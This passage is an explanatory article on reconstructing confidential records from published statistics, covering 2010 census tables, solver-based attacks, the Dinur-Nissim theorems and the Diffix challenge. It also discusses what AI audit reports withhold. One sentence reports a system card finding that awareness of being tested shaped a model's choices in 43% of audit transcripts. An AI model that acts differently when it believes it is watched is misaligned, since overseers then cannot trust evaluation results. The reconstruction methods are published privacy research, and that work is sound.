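# Census Database Reconstruction and What Published Statistics Reveal, from the 2010 US Census to AI Audit Reports

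## What censuses and AI audits publish and what they withhold

A census agency collects answers from every household in a country, promises to keep them confidential, and publishes counts computed from them. A company that tests an AI system for dangerous abilities publishes scores but withholds many of the test questions, most of the system's answers and some of the results. Readers of both want detail because it makes the results useful and lets others check them, but every additional figure is also evidence about the withheld material. Database reconstruction is the practice of working back from published statistics to the records used to compute them. The best-studied case is the 2010 US census. Whether anything similar could be done with an AI audit report depends a good deal on what the report leaves out.

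### From answers to tables

The Constitution requires the United States to count its population every ten years to divide the seats in the House of Representatives among the states. This takes only fifty state totals, but Congress has since added many other uses for the census. *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) mentions two: the Department of Justice relies on block-level counts by race to enforce the Voting Rights Act, and census results help distribute more than $675 billion in federal funds.

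A census first produces microdata, a file with one record per person or household. *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna and Haubach, 2019), a Census Bureau introduction to the subject, lists age, race, sex and income as typical entries in a person's record. A table counts the records that share stated characteristics. In the paper's example, the columns are marital statuses, the rows are age ranges, and each cell holds the number of people with that combination. Tabulating loses information. Someone who sees one table of a neighbourhood by age and another by race learns how many residents are over 65 and how many are Asian, but usually cannot tell from those two tables alone how many are both.

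How much a table can reveal also depends on its schema, the variables and categories the publisher uses to tabulate the data. In 2010 the Bureau gave age in single years, up to 99, for census tracts (areas made up of many blocks). For the blocks themselves it mostly used ranges such as 25 to 29, though one block table gave single years for young people. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), most of them current or former Bureau staff, work out in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* that the block tables together sort age into 38 groups: each year from 0 to 21, then wider ranges, ending with everyone aged 85 and over. The same tables use 63 categories of race, one for every combination of six basic choices, and two of ethnicity, Hispanic or not. If someone is 27, a reader can learn at most from these block counts that the person is between 25 and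 29.

The census block is the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes such counts. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *What are census blocks?* (2011), a census block in a city has a street on every side, while one in a remote area may cover hundreds of square miles. The Bureau draws blocks without regard to population. Of the 11,078,297 blocks in 2010, 6,207,027 had residents, about 50 each on average. Garfinkel and colleagues counted 1,539,183 blocks with between one and seven residents, roughly a quarter of the inhabited ones. In a block with one resident, the usual loss of information does not occur, because every table about the block describes that person.

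### What the Census Act forbids

The census confidentiality rules are in the Census Act, the U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census*. Section 9 bars staff of the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, from using census answers for anything but the statistical purposes for which people supplied them. They also may not let anyone except sworn staff examine individual reports, or publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or establishment supplied. Section 8(b), in the U.S. Code's *Authenticated transcripts or copies of certain returns* (2024), lets the Secretary of Commerce provide copies of tabulations that do not disclose "the information reported by, or on behalf of, any particular respondent". Congress added that condition in 1976.

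A statistic can break these rules without naming anyone. Garfinkel and colleagues imagine a block with two residents and a published average age of 35. Either resident can double the average and subtract their own age to get the other's, so a resident of 30 learns that the neighbour is 40. Publishing nothing would be the surest way to prevent this, but McKenna and Haubach note that the law requires the Bureau both to publish data and to protect them, and that the statutes do not specify how to balance the two duties.

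### The two files behind the 2010 tables

For the 2010 census, the Bureau first cleaned the answers people gave, filled in missing ones, and saved the result as the Census Edited File, the archival record of the census. It then exchanged the locations of some households and saved a second file, the Hundred Percent Detail file, with 308,745,538 records, one for each person counted. The Bureau computed all the published tables from this second file, and it keeps both files confidential.

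The exchange of locations is called swapping. *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*, a Population Reference Bureau guide for data users, describes it as a trade of geographic labels between certain households and similar households nearby, meant to protect people who differ from their neighbours. In its example, a white husband and wife lived on Liberty Island, New York, in 2010, and the Census Bureau swapped their data with those of an Asian household. Anyone who looked up the island in the tables would have got the couple's race wrong. The Census Bureau has kept the details of the method secret, so a reader who finds an odd household in the tables cannot tell whether it really lived there.

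Someone who reconstructs records from the tables can therefore recover, at best, the swapped file. A recovered record matches what a resident told the census only if the Bureau left that household in place. Much of the later argument over the 2010 data is about how often it did.

### Protections up to 2010

Disclosure avoidance refers to the methods an agency uses to keep its statistics from revealing confidential answers. At one point in the last century, Census Bureau staff relied on "eyeballing" tables for revealing entries, according to the Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021). PRB reports that for the 1970 and 1980 censuses the Bureau used suppression, withholding certain tables depending on how many people or households an area had. The Bureau introduced swapping with the 1990 census, and it remained the main protection through 2010.

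Suppression leaves visible gaps but keeps the remaining figures true, while swapping leaves no gaps but makes some figures for small areas false, and the reader cannot tell which. With suppression, a reader who has a total and all but one of its parts can subtract to find the missing part. The agency must therefore withhold further figures, a step called complementary suppression. McKenna and Haubach report that, in its large yearly household survey, the Bureau found it easier to drop the whole table.

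Alongside both methods, the Bureau used aggregation, which means publishing counts instead of records, and trusted it a great deal. Abowd and colleagues trace this trust to an assumption that statistical agencies had shared for half a century, that tables are inherently safer than the microdata they summarise. The rules for 2010 followed from this assumption.

The Bureau considered the full file too revealing to publish even after swapping, so it released a sample. IPUMS USA's *2010 Sample Design and Estimation* gives the sample's size as 10 percent of housing units and 10 percent of people in group quarters, such as dormitories and prisons. A sample protects people because nobody can be sure that a given person is in it. McKenna and Haubach point out that a record that looks unique in the sample may not be unique in the population. The sample identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.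 The Bureau also merged some categories, capped extreme values, replaced some entries with synthetic ones and altered ages in large households.

The tables came from the same swapped file, but none of these further conditions applied to them. They covered the whole population, not a tenth of it, and gave counts for single blocks, even where only one person lived, whereas individual records could be published only with locations of at least 100,000 people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Summary File 1 Technical Documentation* (2011), which accompanied the main release, lists 177 population tables and 58 housing tables at block level. Abowd and colleagues put the total for all the 2010 tables at more than 150 billion statistics, nearly 500 per resident, though many are zeros for empty places.

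McKenna and Haubach observe that protecting a microdata file also protects any table built from it, since a table cannot reveal more than its source. This is a reasonable argument for treating tables more leniently than microdata, but for 2010 it shows only that the tables were no riskier than the swapped file, which the Bureau would not release. Aggregation had to supply the rest of the protection. If a reader can turn the tables back into records, aggregation supplies very little, and the rules for tables contradict the rules for microdata. The Bureau eventually tested this by trying to reconstruct records from its own 2010 tables, and for 2020 it adopted a different method, which adds random noise to the statistics. The Commerce Department banned that method in June 2026.

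### What an AI audit report contains

An AI audit report is a published account of tests of an AI system, carried out by its developer or an outside evaluator. Developers often issue one with a new model and call it a system card. The tests are made up of items, which are questions to answer or tasks to carry out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to give the number of items, at least one sample item with an answer, the average or best score with its uncertainty, and a human score for comparison where one exists. For longer tasks it asks for the number of subtasks, and a report may then give a subtask score, usually the share of items passed in that part of the test. Reports also compare models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1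 compares Mythos 5.1 with the same company's Claude Opus 5 on named hacking tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes four comparative figures from the card for the next version. A sense of being tested shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36%, 35% and 32% for three other Claude models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors' reports also include prose on the risks examined, anything excluded and why, the auditor's conclusions and any reservations.

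Such reports leave out a good deal, for several reasons. Some of the material is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues' sample test item, offered as a model of good practice, requests a protocol to enhance a pathogen. In the sample answer, they black out the pathogen, the genetic change and about 600 words of laboratory steps. Some material is commercially secret, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a company could publish only a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Other material must stay hidden so that the test can be reused, because a model trained on the questions can pass without having the ability being tested. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) therefore has an entry for canaries, unique strings that test-makers put in their files so that developers can find the files and keep them out of training data. For sensitive omissions, McCaslin and colleagues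 recommend that the developer show the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Redaction is now routine enough that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a separate heading for the scope of its redactions.

### Withheld figures and withheld hazard details

Whether a reader can recover omitted material depends on how it is related to the published numbers and has little to do with why it was omitted.

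Readers can sometimes calculate a withheld figure from the published ones. Suppose a test has 48 items in three subtasks of 16, and the developer publishes an overall score of 50% and two subtask scores, 75% and 50%, but omits the third. The model passed 24 items, including 12 in one published subtask and 8 in the other, so it passed 4 of the remaining 16, or 25%. The same subtraction reveals the neighbour's age in the block of two. It works because the missing number went into the published total. The answer key of a multiple-choice test is similarly exposed, because each answer is one of a few letters and every score depends on the key.

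A withheld hazard detail is dangerous content left out of a report, such as a test question or a procedure like the blacked-out laboratory steps. The score on that item records how a grader marked the answer. Very different answers can earn the same mark, so readers can't reconstruct the answer from its score. At most, a score hints at the content. A high score on a subtask named after a laboratory technique suggests that the model can help with the technique, but it doesn't show the reader how to perform it.

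Census tables count people by age, sex and race, so anyone who reconstructs all the records has the confidential content itself. Doing the same with an AI audit report would produce a grid of passes and failures, with one row per test item, but not the items themselves. Could an outsider reconstruct even that grid from the scores in audit reports, and would it reveal anything dangerous?

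## How records can be rebuilt from published tables

How much an outsider can recover from published figures depends on how many different sets of records could have produced them and how much those sets have in common. If only one set could have produced them, publishing the figures amounts to publishing the records. Most real cases fall between that and the opposite extreme, where millions of sets with little in common are possible and the outsider learns little.

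### What counts as reconstruction

Call the confidential dataset D, and let Q(D) stand for the list of statistics that the publisher computed from it. An outsider has Q(D) and wants D. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate-then-Verify*, describe the basic task as a search for a dataset D′ that satisfies

Q(D′) = Q(D).

A full reconstruction finds every D′ that passes this test, ignoring the order of the records. The real dataset, D, is always among them unless the publisher made an error or added noise. If no other dataset passes, the outsider has recovered D exactly. For approximate figures, Wu's lecture notes *Reconstruction Attacks* (2021) relax the test so that D′ need only come within a set margin of each figure.

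Not everyone uses the word this strictly. In *SoK*, for instance, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) use it for an attack in which someone who knows part of a person's record fills in the rest from a synthetic file, an artificial dataset built to resemble the real one. *Data Reconstruction* (2024) observes that earlier work used several definitions suited to particular settings and never settled on one.

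Reconstruction yields records without names. Attaching names to them is a separate step, called reidentification, that needs another source of data. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* describes both steps in the Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables. The Bureau first rebuilt each person's block, age, sex, race and ethnicity, and then linked these records to outside data on people's addresses, ages and sexes. Reidentification can fail even when reconstruction succeeds, for example when two men of the same age live on one block or the outside data are out of date. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, warn that using the quality of a reconstruction to measure reidentification exaggerates the risk.

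Reconstruction also differs from statistical guessing. In a county where 95% of people are white, someone who has never seen a block's tables can guess that a resident is white and will usually be right. The guess would be just as good for a person who never answered the census. Golob and colleagues separate reconstruction from guessing by running the same attack on people whose records went into a release and on similar people whose records did not. Only the difference in success between the groups comes from the individual records, and in their trials on synthetic files most of the success came from the general pattern. A high count of correct records therefore means little without an estimate of how many a good guesser would have got.

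### Three residents

Suppose three people live on a block, and a statistical agency publishes their median age, 30, and their mean age, 44. If ages can run from 0 to 125, three people can have 341,376 combinations of ages. The median fixes the middle age at 30, so the youngest person is between 0 and 30 and the oldest is between 30 and 125. That leaves 31 × 96, or 2,976, combinations.

The mean rules out nearly all of these. Three ages with a mean of 44 add up to 132, and subtracting the middle resident's 30 years leaves 102 for the other two. The youngest can be any age from 0 to 30, and the oldest is then 102 minus that age, so 31 pairs fit. (Garfinkel and colleagues, who devised the example, count 30 because they start at age 1.) The outsider can't yet tell which pair is right, but knows that one resident is 30, another is at least 72 and nobody is over 102.

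Now the agency also publishes a mean age of 80 for residents over 65. Only the oldest resident can be over 65, since the other two are at most 30. The oldest is therefore 80, and the only ages that fit are 22, 30 and 80.

A careful agency would not publish a mean that describes one person, but the last fact needed to rebuild the records can come from elsewhere. *The Philosophy of Differential Privacy* (Bowen and Garfinkel, 2021) gives a version in which a local newspaper prints a photograph of the city's oldest resident, who lives on the block and has just turned 80. The agency does not control the newspaper, and when it published the median and the mean, it had no way to know that one more fact would allow the records to be rebuilt.

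### A block of seven

Garfinkel and colleagues work through a larger case, a fictional block whose seven residents each have an age, a sex, one of two races and a marital status. The agency publishes seven rows of statistics:

| Group | Mean age | Median age | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 38 | 30 | 7 |
| Married adults | 54 | 51 | 4 |
| White | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| Black | 48.5 | 51 | 4 |
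| Black female | 36.7 | 36 | 3 |
| Male | 44 | 30 | 3 |
| Female | 33.5 | 30 | 4 |

It withholds the rows for seven other groups, including single adults and Black males, because its rules forbid statistics based on one or two people.

Four characteristics for each of seven people make 28 unknowns, and every published number becomes a constraint on them. Because the mean age is 38, the seven ages must add up to 7 × 38, or 266. If sex is coded as 0 for female and 1 for male, the seven codes must add up to 3, the number of males. Because the mean male age is 44, the ages of the residents coded 1 must add up to 3 × 44. The researchers number the residents from youngest to oldest, so the fourth resident's age must equal the median, 30. The numbering also stops the computer from reporting the same seven people in a different order as a new answer. A withheld row also supplies a constraint. If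 the agency hides only groups of one or two people, and it hides the row for single adults, there are at most two single adults.

A program called Sugar turns all this into one logical formula with 6,755 true-or-false variables. The researchers pass the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make it true. A typical solver sets one variable arbitrarily and works out what follows for the others. When it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and adds a rule that excludes the combination of values that caused it. One free solver needed about two seconds on a 2013 laptop, and another needed less than a tenth of a second. A solver can also list every solution, and here there was only one.

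The block is small enough to solve by hand. The four Black residents' ages add up to 194, and those of the three Black females add up to 110, so the remaining Black resident is a male of 84. The agency had withheld the row for Black males, but this subtraction recovers it. The three males' ages add up to 132 with a median of 30, so the other two are 30 and 18, and both are white. The white residents' ages add up to 72, so the third is a woman of 24. Among the Black females, the middle age is 36 and the other two ages add up to 74. Since 36 is also the second-lowest age among the four Black residents, whose median is 51, the next age up must be 66, and the youngest is then 8. The four married adults' ages add up to 216, which leaves 50 for the three unmarried residents, who must be those aged 8, 18 and 24 because no other three ages add up to 50.

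Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer object that the attack would have failed if the agency had suppressed the right rows. They have a point about this agency. The first step above subtracts one published row from another to get a withheld number, which is exactly what complementary suppression is supposed to prevent. The obvious repair is to withhold the row for Black females too. Garfinkel and colleagues tried this, and two solutions fitted the remaining rows:

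| The real residents | The other solution |
|---|---|
| 8, female, Black, single | 2, female, Black, single |
| 18, male, white, single | 12, male, white, single |
| 24, female, white, single | 24, female, white, married |
| 30, male, white, married | 30, male, Black, married |
| 36, female, Black, married | 36, female, white, single |
| 66, female, Black, married | 72, female, Black, married |
| 84, male, Black, married | 90, male, Black, married |

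So suppression could protect the block, but the agency would have to withhold more than that one extra row. It could find out how much more only by trying the reconstruction attack on its own table. Garfinkel and colleagues add that even for a moderately small population, it may be computationally infeasible to tell whether the remaining statistics still identify many people.

Hiding small counts is also not enough. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a course chapter on privacy, describes a hypothetical employer who asks a health insurer how many employees who joined before 10 December have lupus, then asks the same about those who joined before 11 December. The answers are 417 and 418. Both counts are large, but if only one person joined on 10 December, the employer learns that this person has lupus. Any regularly updated total can reveal information about a person in the same way.

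Reconstruction problems of this kind are NP-hard, and no known method solves every case quickly. Wu advises against taking much comfort from this, because modern solvers often succeed on the cases that arise in practice. Garfinkel and colleagues doubted in 2018 that their own tools could handle the whole country at once, but an attacker can work on one small area at a time because each has its own tables.

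### Facts that hold in every solution

Both solutions above contain a white woman of 24, a married man of 30 and a woman of 36, so an outsider who can't tell which solution is correct still knows that all three live on the block. When Garfinkel and colleagues restored the row for Black females and removed the two rows for sex, eight solutions fitted the tables, and four of the seven residents had the same complete record in all eight.

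Liu and colleagues built a general method on this observation. They define a claim as a statement that exactly m records in the dataset have certain characteristics, with the other characteristics left open. "Exactly one household here has a Black householder aged 35" is a claim with m = 1. (The householder is the person whose age and race represent the household in the tables.) A claim is verified if it is true in every dataset that fits the published statistics:

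Count(a, D′) = m for every D′ with Q(D′) = Q(D),

where a stands for the characteristics and Count(a, D′) is the number of records in D′ that have them. A verified claim is true of the real dataset, because the real dataset is one of those that fit.

The researchers use a solver to search for a counterexample, because checking every fitting dataset individually would usually take far too long. A counterexample is a dataset that matches all the published statistics but in which the number of such records is not m. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the claim is verified.

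The researchers get claims to test from the "generate" step, in which the solver produces up to 100 datasets that fit the tables and the program keeps only the claims that are true in all of them. This doesn't prove the claims, since another dataset that fits the tables might contradict them. The "verify" step then searches for a counterexample to each remaining claim. If the solver has no answer after three minutes, the researchers count the claim as unverified, so their totals may be too low.

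Liu and colleagues tried the method on census household tables, which are harder to reverse than the tables about people. A household record has ten columns, including the household's size and type, whether its members own or rent the home, the householder's age group and race, and whether anyone is under 18 or over 65. The person records in earlier attacks had only four columns besides location, and a similar number of statistics constrained them. The real household file is confidential, so they used a synthetic one that the Census Bureau had made to resemble it, and took 500 blocks of typical size, with about ten households each.

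At least two datasets fitted the tables for each of the 500 blocks, so an attacker could not have fully recovered any block. But in about 40% of the blocks, the method verified a claim that singled out one household on eight of the ten columns. With six columns, the share was about 80%. Across the sample, the method singled out 484 of 4,930 households on eight columns and 13 on all ten. One verified claim, for a block in Wayne County, Michigan, describes a married couple in a household of four who own their home with a mortgage. They have at least one child under 18 and nobody over 65 at home. The householder is Black, not Hispanic and between 45 and 54.

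Eight columns contain somewhat fewer than eight separate facts because some of the ten columns overlap. Two describe household type, one in more detail than the other, and another records whether a home is vacant, which is already clear if it has a household. Even so, the claims were unlikely to hold by chance. The researchers calculated each claim's chance of holding in a block filled with households drawn at random from the surrounding tract or state. The median chance was under 2% for almost every number of columns, and no claim's chance exceeded 50%.

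The smallest counts made most of the reconstruction possible. Suppose one table shows a single renting household on a block, another shows one renting household there with a Black householder, and a third shows one renting household of four. All three must describe the same household, so a reader can combine the facts without a computer. In the 250 blocks chosen to match the national median size, the method singled out 669 households on six columns. That number fell to 249 when the researchers removed every count of one, about 3% of the statistics, and to 47 when they also removed the zeros. Zeros reveal a lot because each rules out every dataset that contains a household of that description.

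### Records ranked by confidence

An attacker may also settle for records that are probably right. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, describes a method that starts from a randomly generated dataset and adjusts it step by step to bring its statistics closer to the published ones. Each run ends with a somewhat different dataset because the procedure involves chance. The researchers run it 100 times and rank each distinct record by how often it appears across the results.

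The reasoning is that if each run were a random draw from the datasets that fit, a record's frequency across runs would reflect its probability of being in the real one. The researchers have no proof that their procedure draws this way, so they rely on tests with the Census Bureau's synthetic file of people and the same 2010 tables as the Bureau's own attack. They measured the match rate, which is the share of the top k records that appear at least once in the file under attack. For census tracts, with the block left out of each record, the match rate stayed above 90% until k reached about half the number of distinct records in the tract.

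To find out how much of this was guessing, Dick and colleagues compared the attack with lists of likely records drawn from the surrounding county, the state and the whole country, and the attack did better than all of them. In a much harder test, they split a tract's own records at random, attacked one half and used the other half as the list of guesses. The attack did worse than this list when it started from random data, but better when it started from the list itself. They argue that starting from the list is the fair comparison, since an attacker who knows the local pattern well enough to guess from it can also start from it. In further trials on survey files with 16 to 21 columns, the attack did better than the equivalent list even from a random start, using only tables that crossed two columns at a time.

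A ranking is less useful to an attacker than a list of verified claims, because without the real file the attacker can't calculate the match rate and so doesn't know how far down the ranking to trust. Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023), in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, repeated the experiments with the original code and found that the records at the top of the ranking were the ones that the most people shared. Someone with the same block, age, sex, race and ethnicity as nine neighbours is hard to pick out. People with unusual records, who are the easiest to identify, did not appear near the top. The 100 runs also produced 4 to 48 times as many distinct false records as there were distinct records in the real file.

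This last finding is less damaging than it looks, because an attacker would start at the top of the list, where match rates can be high even if many records further down are false. The point about shared records is stronger, because it means the ranking does little to help find the people most at risk. That point may apply less to ordinary blocks, though, because Dick and colleagues deliberately included the largest block in each state, and Sánchez and colleagues note that people in large blocks tend to resemble one another.

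### Only what the tables count

All these methods work because a change in the records would change some published number. They cannot recover a variable that no statistic depends on. Suppose that the seven residents also have occupations, and that no table mentions them. Changing their occupations would leave every published figure the same, so datasets that differ only in the residents' jobs fit the tables equally well. A solver cannot choose between these datasets, even with more computing power, and no claim about a resident's job can pass the test for a verified claim.

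The published statistics also limit how detailed the reconstructed records can be. The solver recovered exact ages on the fictional block because the published means and medians depend on them, whereas the counts in the 2010 block tables would have given only an age range for anyone over 21. Reconstruction can combine characteristics from separate tables, such as a renter's race and household size, but it can't supply a characteristic that none of the statistics used.

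An attacker who wants a resident's occupation must find another source that records it, or guess from the resident's age and race. Such a guess is no more accurate for people on this block than for similar people elsewhere.

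## The theorems on how many statistics expose a database

The tables in the examples so far were all exact, but making each figure slightly wrong does not prevent reconstruction if the publisher releases enough figures. The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in their 2003 paper *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, which contains two theorems on how much error a publisher needs for a given number of statistics. The Census Bureau's chief scientist later cited this work as a reason to abandon traditional ways of publishing confidential data. Whether it supports that conclusion depends on what the theorems assume.

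### One secret bit per person

Dinur and Nissim reduce a database to one secret yes-or-no answer per person. There are n people, and person i has a secret bit, sᵢ, which is 1 if the person has a certain disease, say, and 0 if not. The attacker already knows who is in the database and wants only the bits. A query picks some of the people and asks how many of them have a 1. For a query that picks the set q, the true answer is

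q(s) = the sum of sᵢ over everyone in q.

The publisher returns an answer, a(q), that may be wrong by up to E in either direction:

|a(q) − q(s)| ≤ E.

The theorems hold however the publisher chooses the errors within this limit.

The attacker looks for a list of n bits whose count for every query is within E of the published answer. At least one such list exists, because the true list meets this condition. If there are several, the attacker picks any of them, and the theorems limit how much it can differ from the true list.

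### Answers about every subset

If the publisher answers a query about every possible subset of the people, any candidate database that fits the answers differs from the true one in at most 4E bits.

To prove this, take a candidate c that fits, and let M be the set of people whose true bit is 1 but who have a 0 in c. The publisher answered every query, including the one that counts the 1s in M. The true answer is |M|, the number of people in M, so the published answer is at least |M| − E. But c has a 0 for everyone in M, so its count is 0, and because c fits, the published answer is at most E. Therefore |M| − E ≤ E, so M contains at most 2E people.

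Let F be the set of people whose true bit is 0 but who have a 1 in c. The true answer for F is 0, so the published answer is at most E. The candidate's count for F is |F|, so the published answer is at least |F| − E. Therefore |F| − E ≤ E, and F also contains at most 2E people. Every wrong bit belongs to M or F, so c has at most 4E wrong bits.

With 100 people and answers that are never off by more than 5, the attacker gets at least 80 of the 100 bits right, compared with about 50 from tossing a coin for each person. The publisher's answers to the queries about M and F rule out any candidate with too many mistakes, so the attacker never needs to know who is in either set.

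The theorem also implies that, to keep an attacker from getting 60 of the 100 bits right, a publisher must give at least one answer that is off by 10 or more. *What is Aggregate?* points out that an error that large on a scale from 0 to 100 makes an answer useless for most purposes.

The guarantee means less when the secret is rare. If only five of the 100 people have the disease, an attacker who marks everyone healthy is right about 95 of them without seeing any answers. If the published answers may be off by up to 5, that list can fit every one of them, although it identifies none of the patients.

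It is also hard to imagine a publisher answering every query. A hundred people have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, more than 10³⁰.

### Fewer answers with smaller errors

Dinur and Nissim's other theorem needs far fewer answers, but they must be more accurate. If the error is well below the square root of n, the attacker can recover nearly all the bits from random subsets, and the number of subsets required grows only as a polynomial in n. *What is Aggregate?* proves a version with 20n subsets, in which each person has an even chance of being in each subset. With very high probability, any candidate that fits has at most

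256E²

wrong bits. For a million people and errors of up to 10, this means 20 million answers and at most 25,600 wrong bits, under 3% of the total. The guarantee runs out when E reaches 62.5, because 256E² is then a million. (The course chapter notes that a more careful proof would improve both constants.)

The proof again shows that the answers rule out every bad candidate. If a candidate has m wrong bits, each wrong bit in a random subset shifts the candidate's count up or down by one relative to the true count. These shifts can partly cancel, but they usually leave a difference on the order of √m. For each random subset, the chance that the difference is at least √m/4 is at least one in ten. If m is 256E² or more, a difference that large is at least 4E, which is more than the permitted errors can explain, so the subset rules the candidate out.

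The chance that all 20n subsets fail to rule out a given bad candidate is at most (9/10)²⁰ⁿ, which is less than (1/4)ⁿ. There are only 2ⁿ candidates, so the chance that any bad candidate remains is less than 2ⁿ × (1/4)ⁿ, or (1/2)ⁿ. With 100 people, that is less than one in 10³⁰.

The square root of n matters because it is also roughly the size of sampling error. If the n people are a random sample from a larger population, the number with the disease would vary by about √n from one sample to the next. A researcher studying the larger population would hardly notice added errors smaller than that, but errors that small fail to protect the bits. Census users have more reason to care about errors of this size, since a census is supposed to count everyone.

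No attack can do much better than this. *What is Aggregate?* shows why with a simple defence: the publisher draws a random fifth of the records, computes every answer from those, and multiplies by five. The answers contain no information about the other four-fifths of the people, so an attacker can only guess their bits and will get about half of them wrong, or 40% of the whole database. Yet with 20n queries, the errors are only slightly larger than √n, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. The same defence shows that an attacker who gets only a polynomial number of answers can't reconstruct a large database when the errors are, say, 1% of n, although one who gets answers about every subset can.

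This defence prevents reconstruction but gives no one much privacy, because the people in the sample may have their bits exposed and nobody knows beforehand who will be sampled. An attacker's failure to rebuild most of a database is therefore weak evidence that a publication is safe.

### Solving for the bits

The theorems guarantee that a fitting candidate is close to the truth, but the attacker still has to find one. Trying all 2ⁿ lists is impossible even for 100 people. Instead, the attacker can allow each bit to be any number between 0 and 1. The search then becomes a linear program, a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers solve even large linear programs quickly. The attacker then rounds each number to 0 or 1.

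Suppose that a publisher releases three noisy counts about Ann, Bob and Cara:

- Ann and Bob: 1.2
- Bob and Cara: 1.8
- Ann and Cara: 1.0

The only numbers that match are 0.2 for Ann, 1 for Bob and 0.8 for Cara. Rounding gives 0, 1 and 1. If those are the true bits, the exact counts were 1, 2 and 1, and the noise did not protect anyone.

When there are many more answers than people, usually no set of numbers matches every answer. Dinur and Nissim's linear program accepts any numbers that keep every error within a fixed limit. In 2007 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar published a version that instead minimises the total error. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, credit them with an attack that still works when a small share of the answers are wildly wrong, and that needs only a fixed multiple of n queries. A publisher therefore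 can't protect the database by making a few answers wildly wrong and keeping the rest accurate.

### An attack on a commercial system

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) reports using the attack on a commercial product, Diffix, which sits between an analyst and a confidential database. Diffix let analysts ask an unlimited number of counting questions and added random noise to each answer. It also suppressed small counts, altered extreme values and restricted the kinds of questions analysts could write. Its maker, Aircloak, ran a challenge from December 2017 to May 2018, with prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

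The main difficulty was asking about random subsets of clients. Diffix added more noise for every condition in a question, so listing a subset's members would have added enough noise to hide the answer. Cohen and Nissim instead selected clients using arithmetic on their identification numbers. A typical question multiplied each number by a prime, raised the result to a fractional power, and counted the clients for whom a particular digit of the outcome was divisible by 2 or 5. The resulting set was unrelated to the clients' finances and random enough for the attack, but required only one condition.

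They tried this on real records of 827 loans from a Czech bank. One range of identification numbers contained 73 loans, and they aimed to find out which had the status "C". Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds of its answers were within 4 of the truth. After 3,500 questions, the linear program correctly classified all 73 loans. It also made no errors on three other ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 loans.

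The researchers had known in advance which identification numbers were in use. To test whether an attacker could succeed without this knowledge, they simulated the system's answers for a range of 100 possible numbers, 12 of them in use. The attack found 11 of the 12 and made no false identifications.

Further simulations varied the number of queries and the amount of noise. With 100 people and noise with a standard deviation of 4, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 random subset queries and 99% at 2,050. With queries that subtract the count outside each subset from the count inside it, accuracy passed 95% at 1,050. With 2,550 subset queries, accuracy fell below 99% when the standard deviation reached 5 and below 95% at 7. Every linear program took less than four seconds to solve on a laptop.

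The attack did far better than the theorem guarantees. For 100 people and errors of up to 4, the limit of 256E² is 4,096 wrong bits, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 bits to get wrong. Random noise of this kind also sometimes exceeds any fixed limit on its size. A publisher that calculated its risk from the theorem's constants would have badly underestimated it.

Aircloak said it had fixed the weakness, though Cohen and Nissim had not examined the new restrictions when they wrote. The attack depended on a system that answered thousands of questions the attacker chose. A census agency chooses its own tables, and none of them counts people by the digits of an identification number.

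### From chosen subsets to ordinary statistics

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues observe that the simplest form of the attack requires someone to name individual rows of the database, which ordinary statistics do not allow. They show that attackers can often get equivalent information from the kinds of results that agencies and researchers publish.

In their setting, each of n people has one secret bit and d other yes-or-no characteristics, which the attacker knows. In earlier work with Jonathan Ullman, they studied a publisher that releases every table crossing the secret with k of the other characteristics. If the noise in each entry is well below √n, an attacker can recover nearly all the secrets once d is around the k-th root of n, leaving aside logarithmic factors. For 10,000 people and tables that cross the secret with two characteristics at a time, that is about 100 characteristics,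 or 4,950 tables.

The 2012 paper extends the attack to statistics that do not look like subset counts, such as the error rate of a classifier, a rule that predicts the secret from the known characteristics. The attacker can apply the rule to each person and separate those it predicts to be healthy from those it predicts to be ill. The errors are the people in the first group whose bit is 1 and the people in the second whose bit is 0. The published error rate is the total number of errors divided by n, which gives a linear equation in the secret bits, just as a subset count does.

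The same trick works for any sum over the records. If person i contributes g(0) when the bit is 0 and g(1) when it is 1, the contribution equals

g(0) + sᵢ × (g(1) − g(0)),

which is linear in sᵢ however complicated g is. Regression coefficients come from a procedure that looks nothing like counting, but the fitted coefficients must satisfy equations in which a sum over all the records equals zero. An attacker who knows the other characteristics can turn each of these into a linear equation about the secrets. The guarantee for regressions needs many more characteristics than the one for tables, with d at least proportional to n.

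These theorems cover a much wider range of publications, but they assume that the publisher systematically releases statistics on many combinations of characteristics. The main results also assume that people's characteristics come from a random process. The theorems describe what happens as n grows large and don't give constants for a block of 50 residents. So they make it plausible that a big set of census tables exposes the records, but they do not prove it for any particular set.

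### The "death knell"

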